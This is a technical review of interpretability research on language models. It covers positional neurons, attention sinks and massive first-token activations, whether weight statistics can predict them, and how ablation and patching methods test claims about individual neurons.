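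Their main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4, which has the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. Deleting the neuron's positive activation reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output, as the score predicts. They show five more pairs of neurons and heads, including three layer 14 neurons that act on the same layer 15 head. They report effect sizes only in plots of individual tokens and give no average. They also measure effects only up to the head's output, so the experiment doesn't show how much these neurons affect the model's predictions.

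Newer models also have heads that mostly attend to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing the heads that attended most strongly to the first token barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These heads could still matter on other text, as a head that responds to apostrophes might. The experiment also doesn't show whether individual neurons control these heads.

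*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) traced the attention sink in LLaMa 2 13B to an early MLP layer that writes a very large vector at the first token. The vector attracts attention from heads in later layers but produces almost nothing when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

### Comparing neurons with position vectors

In a model with learned position vectors, researchers can multiply a neuron's reading vector by each position vector, just as vocabulary projection does with tokens. The resulting curve shows which positions push the neuron towards firing.

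Suppose a model has four positions with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a neuron with the reading vector (2, 0) and a bias of −1. Including the bias, the neuron's input from position alone is 1, −1, −3 and −1. If tokens add between −0.5 and 0.5, a ReLU neuron fires at the first position on every text and nowhere else. If they add anything from −4 to 4, it can fire or stay silent at any position. We can calculate both the input from each position and the range of what tokens add from the weights, so the weights are enough to identify a strong positional neuron in this simple setting.

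Position vectors also affect the residual stream. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) studied a few residual-stream coordinates, which it calls "neurons", that have unusually large values in BERT and RoBERTa. These coordinates contributed more than others to predicting a token's position, and they did not appear in a RoBERTa model trained without position vectors.

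Real MLP neurons also receive input from attention, and normalization mixes the position and token parts. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested how well the weights predict the positional signal anyway. They passed each position vector p through the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small without any token and defined the result as the effective positional encoding:

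EPE = p + MLP₁(p)

They then ran the block on real token embeddings with and without the position vector and took the difference between the outputs. The median cosine similarity between this difference and the EPE was above 0.82 at every position tested and above 0.99 at the first position.

That comparison left out attention and normalization. When Ran-Milo and colleagues included both, the median cosine at the first position was 0.76. They did not repeat this test at later positions, where attention mixes in earlier tokens. They also cut all texts to 40 tokens, so the results cover only the first 40 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

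Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to the model | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 1.7% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keep its position vector | 56.1% |
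| After the first MLP block, swap the EPEs of the first two tokens | 3.5% |
| At the same point, swap their original position vectors | 55.7% |
| Skip every MLP block | 28.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the first token's position, not on which token it is. Later layers locate the sink from the signal that the first MLP block has processed, since swapping the original vectors at that point has almost no effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues calculated this signal from weights alone, so weights can predict a position-dependent role if researchers compare them with the right vectors. They tested the whole block, but its output is a sum over neurons, so the same calculation could be done for each neuron.

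### Rotary models have no position vector

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary position encoding instead, which rotates each head's queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If the rotation is 10 degrees per token, the rotations of a query at position 50 and a key at position 47 differ by 30 degrees, as do those of a query at 150 and a key at 147. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding adds no position vector to the residual stream, so there is none to compare with a neuron's reading vector.

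Some information about absolute position still reaches the model, and Ruscio and colleagues traced it to two sources. One is the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. A head that scores all available tokens equally gives the first token 100% of its attention at the first position, 50% at the second, 33% at the third and 1% at the hundredth. The other source is the residual stream, where later heads pick up the first token's fixed state and pass it on.

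Together, these sources could make a neuron positional. If the head in this example writes a fixed vector v when it reads the first token, it adds v/2 at the second position and v/3 at the third. A neuron that reads v could easily respond differently at these two positions, but its response could hardly differ between the 100th and 101st, where the head adds v/100 and v/101.

Measurements match this pattern. Ruscio and colleagues first accounted for the distance between tokens as flexibly as possible, then calculated how much more of the variation in attention they could explain by adding absolute position. The effect was strongest on the first five tokens, fell to about a quarter of that strength over the next seven, and halved again by token 25. In the heads with the largest effect, absolute position explained another 5% of the variation in Llama 3.2 1B, 11% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 24% in Mistral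 7B.

In Llama and Mistral, the attention sink also moves with the beginning-of-text marker. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8, a strong sink appeared there. In GPT-2, by contrast, the sink remained after the first token's embedding was removed. In a model like Llama, a neuron that seems to respond to the first position may instead respond to the marker, whose embedding researchers can compare with the neuron's weights.

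The position projection fails most clearly in a model with no position encoding. Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them also developed many strong positional neurons, though no oscillatory ones. Recording when these neurons fire reveals their role, but the projection can't, because the model has no position vectors to compare them with.

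Researchers have not settled how a causal transformer without positional encodings keeps track of position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, suggest that it uses the similarity between vectors, which is greater for neighbouring positions than for distant ones. This pattern can occur even in randomly initialized models.

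The number of positional neurons in current models is also uncertain, because Ruscio and colleagues studied attention rather than MLP neurons. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to predict a token's position from its hidden state. The probes explained up to 99% of the variance when the models used learned position vectors, but at most 32% when they used rotary encoding. These models were encoders, which process text in both directions and have no causal mask. Llama-style models have a causal mask, which is an additional source of position information, so their hidden states may contain more of it.

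### Adding a single text

Neurons that respond to the surrounding text pose a related problem, because attention brings them information from many positions. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small using the weights and one short "calibration text". The method works as follows:

1. Split each head's attention to an earlier token into a factor for its position and a factor for its content. Dividing the product by a total over all tokens gives the attention weight.
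2. Choose heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Their totals average over many tokens, so they vary little between texts of the same kind. Six heads qualify.
3. Measure these totals on the calibration text and treat them as constants.
4. Calculate from the weights how much each word in the vocabulary would add to a neuron's input if it appeared in the context.

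With the totals fixed, the context's effect on a neuron is a weighted sum:

effect = sum over positions i of (position weight of i) × (contribution of the token at i)

Gibson ranked the 3,072 neurons by their 20th-largest contribution in absolute value and set the threshold so that at least 100 passed. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words like "favour", "centre" and "Labour" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so recording activations there would not have revealed it.

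Gibson then compared the predicted effects with the actual input from the six heads on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the typical prediction left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The test covers only the input from these heads. The neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads.

The method did worse on unusual texts. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, it consistently underestimated the effect of the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the". Code also produces different totals, and Gibson suggests calibrating on code when studying neurons that respond to code.

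Rotary encoding is also an obstacle here, because a head could prefer one token to another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones. Content and position would then no longer be separate factors. Gibson could not rule this out after a preliminary look at Pythia models, and set rotary models aside.

None of these studies compared weight-only and activation-based measures on the same position-dependent neurons, and it appears that no other published study has either. The evidence therefore comes from separate experiments on OPT, GPT-2 and rotary models. GPT-2 would suit a direct comparison, because researchers could check each position neuron's curve, computed from the weights, against its recorded firing rate.

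### How averages hide position

Recording activations doesn't solve the problem if researchers then average over positions. Suppose neuron X has an activation of 60 on the first of 1,000 tokens and 0.1 on the other 999, while neuron Y has an activation of 0.2 on every token. The average for X is (60 + 999 × 0.1) / 1,000, or about 0.16:

| Summary | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.16 | 0.2 |
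| Share of tokens on which it is active | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information between firing and position | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum activation | 60 | 0.2 |
| Average at the first position | 60 | 0.2 |

X ranks below Y by average activation. Mutual information doesn't help, because it counts X as active everywhere and ignores the size of its activation. The maximum shows that X is unusual, but a neuron that responds strongly to a rare word could have the same maximum. Only a separate average for each position shows that X's peak occurs at the first token.

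Many analyses leave out the first token. Voita and colleagues excluded it when counting token detectors because it accounted for most of the activity of many neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues excluded it when comparing neurons across models. Excluding the first token keeps it from dominating the statistics, but also reduces the average and maximum of neuron X to 0.1.

Attribution scores can be negative, so they can also cancel out when added up over positions. A neuron that adds 3 to an answer's logit through its activity at one token and subtracts 3 through its activity at another has a total score of zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns about this cancellation in circuit discovery, which usually makes one decision per connection for all positions. In the paper's check on five models, however, a measure of similarity between circuits was nearly the same whether or not the scores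 were first added up over positions.

Averaging also assumes that every token is equally informative. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which averages hidden states over a whole turn of a conversation, cites evidence against this assumption. Models can store a summary of a sentence at its full stop and information about a person or place at the last token of the name.

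Scoring every position separately avoids these problems but produces far more scores. For a single text of 1,000 tokens, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 459 million. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reduces the computation needed by using gradients to estimate the importance of each component at every layer and position. It then adds up the scores at each position to find the tokens that matter most to the prediction.

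## Why do the largest first-token activations escape weight statistics?

In many language models, a few numbers in the residual stream at the first token are thousands of times larger than the rest. Summaries of the weights, such as the largest entry in each layer, can miss where these values arise, because a layer produces them only when a token's vector points in one particular direction. Researchers discovered the values by running models on text. Once they understood the mechanism, they could also find the responsible layers and coordinates in the weights of Llama models.

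### What running the models revealed

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to several models and plotted every value in the residual stream at a middle layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The term refers to coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neuron activations.

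Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations in a text. They always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B also has them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 7B they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

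To see whether the models need these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests, where guessing would score about 40%:

| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
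| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no damage. The models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but not on how they vary between texts. Ablation would rank these activations among the most important values in the model if it replaced them with zeros, but among the least important if it replaced them with their averages.

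Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters super weights, and Apple's summary of the work, *The Super Weight*, pairs them with "super activations". Yu and colleagues describe their search as data-free, but it includes one forward pass, so it doesn't rely on weights alone.

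A forward pass helps because it reveals each neuron's activation, which is multiplied by an entry of W_out to give the neuron's contribution to one coordinate of the residual stream. Suppose a neuron's activation is 500 and one coordinate jumps by 1,500 in the same layer. A weight of 3 between the two would explain the whole jump. If the activation were 0.1, the same weight would add only 0.3, too little to notice.

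### How the first token gets its massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. They describe it in most detail for Llama 2 7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block just multiplies its normalized vector by a fixed matrix, whatever the rest of the text contains.
2. This matrix turns the vector towards a particular direction, the trigger direction.
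3. In one or two early MLP blocks, a few neurons have gate and input vectors that point almost the same way, and unusually large writing weights for a few coordinates. They respond strongly to the trigger direction and write extreme values to those coordinates.
4. The blocks in between change these coordinates very little, so the extreme values stay in the stream. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.
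5. Meanwhile, many attention heads use the first token as a sink.

The amplification in step 3 is so strong because it squares its input. Unlike most gated neurons, these read the same direction twice and multiply the results. When the gate value is large and positive, SiLU returns it almost unchanged. The amount that the whole block writes to coordinate k is then approximately

output_k = λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos²(s, x)

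Here x is the normalized input, s is the trigger direction with length 1, d is the number of coordinates, and λ_k depends only on the weights. With d = 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, and an invented λ_k of 1, the formula gives:

| Cosine between input and trigger direction | Value written |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 655 |
| 0.8 | 2,621 |

The weights are the same in every row. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they grow together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

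Normalization then makes the first token's vector almost the same in every text. Suppose two of the 4,096 coordinates hold 2,600 and −1,500, and the others are all about 0.5 in size. Dividing by the root mean square turns these into 55, −32 and about 0.01. Another token with the same two extreme values would be nearly identical after normalization, even if all its other coordinates were different. Each later head therefore computes almost the same key for such tokens in any text. If a head's queries are usually closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the token acts as a sink for that head. Neurons that switch heads off do so by turning the query towards the first token's key.

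### Almost any token will do in the first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on which token comes first. They placed each token in the vocabulary at position 0 and counted how many developed massive activations:

| Model | Vocabulary | Share with massive activations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 99.65% | 111 |
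| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 152,064 | 98.40% | 2,477 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 152,064 | 98.40% | 2,419 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 151,936 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 151,936 | 99.93% | 112 |

The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings have hardly moved from their starting values. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions, though the paper gives no counts. A massive activation can therefore occur without a beginning-of-text marker. This is compatible with the earlier finding that moving the marker to position 8 in a Llama model's input creates a sink there, since a model can produce the trigger direction in more than one way.

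The fixed matrix in step 1 explains why the rest of the text makes no difference, but it doesn't by itself explain why nearly all tokens end up pointing in almost the same direction despite starting from different embeddings.

Delimiters can reach the trigger direction because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this starts with RMSNorm's learned gains. RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by its gain, so vectors that are large in the high-gain coordinates come out longer. With gains of 3 and 1, for example, the vector (1.4, 0.2) becomes (4.2, 0.2), with a length of 4.2, while (0.2, 1.4) becomes (0.6, 1.4), with a length of 1.5. The embeddings of full stops and newlines line up with the gains, so their vectors come out long, and in several heads they attend mostly to themselves. They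 are then in nearly the same situation as a first token, and the same matrices turn them towards the trigger direction.

This account does not explain why only the first full stop or newline has massive activations in Llama 2 7B, since later ones have the same embeddings. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) also found that first tokens and later tokens get their very long vectors through different computations, so the two cases may be less alike than the account implies.

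### Where general weight statistics fail

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, compared weights and extreme activations layer by layer in GPT-nano, a model with 124 million parameters whose MLP has no gate. The extreme values they studied are activations of MLP neurons, measured just before the down-projection (W_out), rather than values in the residual stream. They are largest in the early layers. The figures below are averages over 23 training runs with different nonlinear functions and types of normalization:

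| | Layers 1 to 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest down-projection weight | 2.30 | 2.86 |
| Standard deviation of down-projection weights | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| Largest up-projection weight | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Largest neuron activation | 42 | 39 |

Someone who looked for the spikes by finding the largest weights would therefore look in the wrong layers. The down-projection could not have caused them anyway, because it acts after the neurons have computed their activations. The inputs to the up-projection (W_in) were moderate too. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that a few tokens' vectors line up with particular rows of the up-projection.

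Alignment between weights and inputs can produce a large activation on its own. If a row has 768 weights that are all 0.15 in size, and the inputs are all 1 in size, their dot product is typically about 4 in size when the signs match at random and 115 when they all match. No single weight or input is unusual in either case. Shvetsov and colleagues could not explain why this alignment occurs for particular tokens in particular layers.

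Their result is compatible with the finding of unusually large writing weights in Llama 2 7B, because it concerns different models and a different type of spike. They also argue that spikes do not require a gate, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues' own training experiments support this. In Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters trained from scratch, the largest residual-stream value was 3,369 with an ungated GELU MLP and 3,818 with the usual gated one. In models with a single linear layer in place of each MLP, or with attention layers only, large values built up gradually over several layers and reached about 690 and 640 respectively.

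Statistics of the MLP weights can also miss the contribution of normalization. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Just before that layer's MLP, normalization makes the first token's vector much longer than those of other tokens, because more of it lies in coordinates with large gains. The MLP then amplifies it further. They found that the MLP is the main source of the massive activations and that normalization regulates their size. They report that these activations begin in a single layer across model families and sizes, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two MLP blocks for Qwen 2.5 7B, in its fourth and fifth layers. The onset is therefore early and sudden, but not always in one layer.

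### Reading the amplifier from the weights

The weights do reveal the amplifier if researchers combine them in the right way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiply the normalization gains into the reading weights and calculate a matrix for each coordinate k of each MLP block's output:

U_k = sum over neurons i of W_out[k, i] × g_i u_iᵀ

Here g_i is neuron i's gate vector and u_i its input vector. They then take the Frobenius norm of U_k, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm depends on how the neurons' contributions combine as well as on the size of their weights. Suppose ten neurons each contribute a matrix of norm 1. If all ten read the same direction and write with the same sign, U_k has a norm of 10. If they read ten perpendicular directions, the norm is about 3.2. Statistics calculated separately for each neuron would be the same in both cases.

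In Llama 2 7B, the coordinates with exceptionally large norms are exactly those with massive activations, and these norms occur only in the blocks that create or cancel the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, the method picks out coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, which again match the activations. The trigger direction can also be found from the weights. For the affected coordinates, the symmetric part of U_k has one eigenvalue orders of magnitude larger than the others, and its eigenvector is the trigger direction. This eigenvalue is λ_k in the formula above, where it multiplies a square. Because the square can't be negative, the sign of λ_k determines whether the block writes a positive or a negative value.

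A search by this norm would have found the right places in Llama 2 7B without running any text through the model. But researchers had no reason to calculate it until recorded activations led them to the mechanism, and the published norms cover only Llama models. Simpler statistics can occasionally give a hint too. For example, the GPT-2 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token have large weight norms.

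The amplifier's weights still don't show which tokens will activate it. For the first position, researchers can find out without a collection of texts by running each token on its own through the model. A delimiter later in a text can also attend to earlier tokens, so whether it reaches the trigger direction can depend on them.

### A larger value is not necessarily a more important one

Which coordinates carry massive activations depends partly on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked these coordinates through training in their own 51-million-parameter models and in the Pythia family. Three versions of Pythia 410M trained from different random starting points had no overlap in their top three coordinates. Within one run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Researchers therefore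 have to locate these coordinates again in each newly trained model.

The size of the largest first-token activations depends heavily on weight decay during training. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak at a constant learning rate, the median size of the values at the sink token kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. They also warn against measuring a massive activation only by its ratio to the median, because the median can fall faster than the largest value during training, making the ratio rise while the activation shrinks.

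Training may produce such large values because they protect the first token from large updates. Many later tokens attend to it, so their gradients add up there, but normalization divides those gradients by the root mean square of the token's vector. In the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues removed one large coordinate at a time and found that the gradient depended on the size of the whole vector. Removing the massive activation changed that size by only about 5%, because other coordinates were nearly as large. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, so the result may not hold for them.

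Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tested whether a model needs large values at all. They changed one training choice at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model. A head counts as a sink head here if, on average, it gives more than 30% of its attention to a single position in the first half of the text:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
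| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function that bounds each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head, controlled by the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Without weight decay, the largest value more than tripled, predictions became slightly worse, and fewer heads had sinks. Two of the changes to normalization removed most of the large values but left the sinks in place. The attention gate removed most of the large values and most of the sinks without raising perplexity, probably because the heads could then reduce their output without a sink.

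Setting Llama 2's massive activations to zero ruins the model because its later layers learned to depend on them, but a model trained with a different design can predict text equally well without them.

### Do newer models follow the same pattern?

Many recent models replace most of their ordinary attention layers with linear attention or similar recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 public models of this kind with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. These models also have massive activations, but the activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer instead of appearing once near the start and staying constant.

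The position of the attention layers seems to cause the difference. When Su and colleagues trained small models with a single ordinary attention layer and moved that layer, the peak moved with it. Using ordinary attention in more layers raises the values between peaks. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, they averaged 18% of peak height when one layer in 12 used ordinary attention, and 78% when one in three did.

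In six hybrid models, deleting the four largest values at the input to every ordinary attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22% to 64%. As with Llama 2, this shows that the later layers rely on these values, but not that the values carry information about the text. The weights may still show where such large values arise, but searching only the early layers, where Llama's amplifier is, would miss most of them.

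## How is a claim about a neuron tested?

To check whether a neuron matters, researchers usually replace its activation and measure how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the later layers respond to it. In a related test on Llama 2, setting the model's massive activations to zero ruins it, but setting them to their average values changes almost nothing.

### What should replace the activation?

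Five kinds of replacement are common:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is a normal resting value for this neuron |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a set of texts | Later layers treat the average as neutral |
| Resample | The neuron's activation on another text, chosen at random | The other text has nothing to do with the behaviour |
| Counterfactual | The neuron's activation on an edited version of the same text | The edit removes only the information under study |
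| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The texts used to find the constant are representative |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can harm a model's performance. In deletion, the model loses the information the activation carried about the text. In spoofing, the new value adds false information, so the model treats the text as if it were different text or enters a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on most text and drops to 0 only on French. Setting it to 0 on an English sentence makes the later layers process the sentence as if it were French, which could do far more damage than losing the information would.

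Their own method aims to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the activation with

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss between the ablated and the original output

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the current text can do better, because a random replacement does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. If zeroing a component raises the loss by 0.9 and replacing it with a* raises the loss by 0.1, at least 0.8 of the 0.9 increase comes from spoofing.

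Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which changes the names in the sentence, as the reference. Its rank correlation was 0.59 with zero ablation, 0.83 with both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 with optimal ablation.

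However, optimal and mean ablation can miss a neuron that makes the same contribution on every test sentence. If every sentence needs the verb "are" and a neuron always adds 3 to the logit for "are", the mean or optimal constant that replaces its activation also adds 3, so the neuron appears useless. Replacing Llama 2's massive activations with their averages did no damage for the same reason. A constant contribution shows up only if the replacement value comes from outside the task, such as zero or an average over general text.

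Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values on smaller units. They call these units neurons, but they are coordinates of an attention head's output before the output matrix, not MLP neurons. The researchers chose half of these units at random, replaced them all at once, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly:

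| Replacement | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Each unit's most common value | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% |
| Activations from random or generated text | 18% to 27% | 26% to 30% |

The three constants did similar damage, probably because most of these units have values centred on zero. Resampling did much more damage, perhaps because half the units then carried information about the same wrong text. This order does not always hold, and in RoBERTa, replacing 90% of the units with zero left an accuracy of 11%, while replacing them with the most common value left only 6%.

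### How much does an ablation change a single neuron?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied replacement values for the activations of individual MLP neurons. They had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judge whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

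To compare ablations, they put every replacement value v on one scale:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements of the pair. The result λ is the "dose". A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation from the opposite statement. Take an invented neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and an average of 4.5 over all statements:

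| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Mean (4.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement (6) | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement (2) | −1 | 1 |

On the false statement, zero ablation doubles the neuron's signal, which would make the right verdict more likely. On the true statement, it erases the signal and also pushes the neuron past its normal value for a false statement. In a model that responds linearly, these two errors cancel out in the average, but they still distort the result for each statement.

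Mean ablation can also go wrong if the two activations are close together. With activations of 4.1 and 3.9 and the same average of 4.5, the dose on the first statement is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses up to 5.1 in absolute value for mean ablation. For resampling, the variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48, compared with 1 for a random choice between 1 and −1. Setting the neuron to m gives a dose of exactly 0, but this requires matched pairs of prompts, which aren't available for many behaviours.

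### Moving an activation from one run to another

Activation patching copies an activation between two runs of the model. In the usual form, researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and on a corrupted version that hides the subject. They then insert one component's clean activation into the corrupted run and calculate how much of the lost answer comes back:

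restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the probability of "Paris" is 30% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 16% after patching, the component restores 6 of the 20 lost percentage points, or 30%.

How the prompt is corrupted also affects the result. An earlier study of GPT-2 XL added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. Li and Janson replaced these embeddings with an optimal constant. Restoring the output of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant distinguishes the layers more clearly, but it may not locate the facts more accurately, because nobody knows independently which layers store or move them.

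### Moving weights from one model to another

Copying a neuron's activation can restore a behaviour even if the neuron only passes on what earlier layers have computed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies weights instead. The method uses a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. For each neuron, it copies the gate, input and writing vectors from the trained model into the base model, and runs both models on the same prompt.

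Activation patching and weight patching can identify different neurons. Suppose neuron A in the trained model detects the instruction to write in capitals and has an activation of 4, while the same neuron in the base model stays at 0. In both models, neuron B doubles A's activation. Copying B's activation of 8 into the base model restores the behaviour, so activation patching identifies B. Copying B's weights changes nothing, because they are the same in both models. Copying A's weights gives A an activation of 4 and B an activation of 8, so weight patching identifies A, the neuron that training changed.

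The researchers tested this on six instructions, such as using no commas or writing only in capitals. To locate the neurons, they measured how closely the residual stream matched a direction that the instruction adds in the trained model, rather than grading the answers. On the capitals task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads and neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons had a strong effect, and so did restoring them.

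Patching every neuron's weights in this model took 25 hours on three graphics cards. A gradient-based estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons. But in the 8-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the overlap was only 53% and 49%, so a neuron on the estimated list still needs an exact test.

Weight patching can only find what differs between the two models. A neuron with the same weights in both gets a score of zero, even if it is essential to both. The scores depended mainly on the gate and input vectors, and copying the writing vectors alone identified the neurons much less well. Training seems to have had more effect on when these neurons fire than on what they write, and a vocabulary projection of their writing vectors would not show the change in firing.

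### Necessary, sufficient or specific?

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back while the other candidates remain ablated. It is specific if it affects this behaviour much more than others. Each property needs its own test, as two neurons, A and B, can show:

| Intervention | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
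|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | Behaviour remains | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate A and B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Ablate both, then restore A | Behaviour returns | Behaviour still fails |

In the middle column, A is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who only ablates it would dismiss it. In the last column, A is necessary but not sufficient, so someone who only restores it would dismiss it. Arora and colleagues' faithfulness and completeness measures for circuits follow the same logic.

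Whether a neuron is sufficient for an answer depends on which other parts of the model the researcher leaves intact. A neuron that restores an answer in an otherwise working model still relies on the layers that supply its input and use its output.

To test specificity, researchers apply the same intervention to other behaviours. Sun, Zhang and colleagues chose 2,000 early neurons for each of six instructions, copied each set's weights into the base model, and tested it on all six. The largest recovery was usually on the instruction they had chosen the neurons for, but the others often improved too, so these neurons are only partly specific.

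### Why can an important neuron look dispensable?

The problem in the middle column of that table occurs in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the right name into the answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

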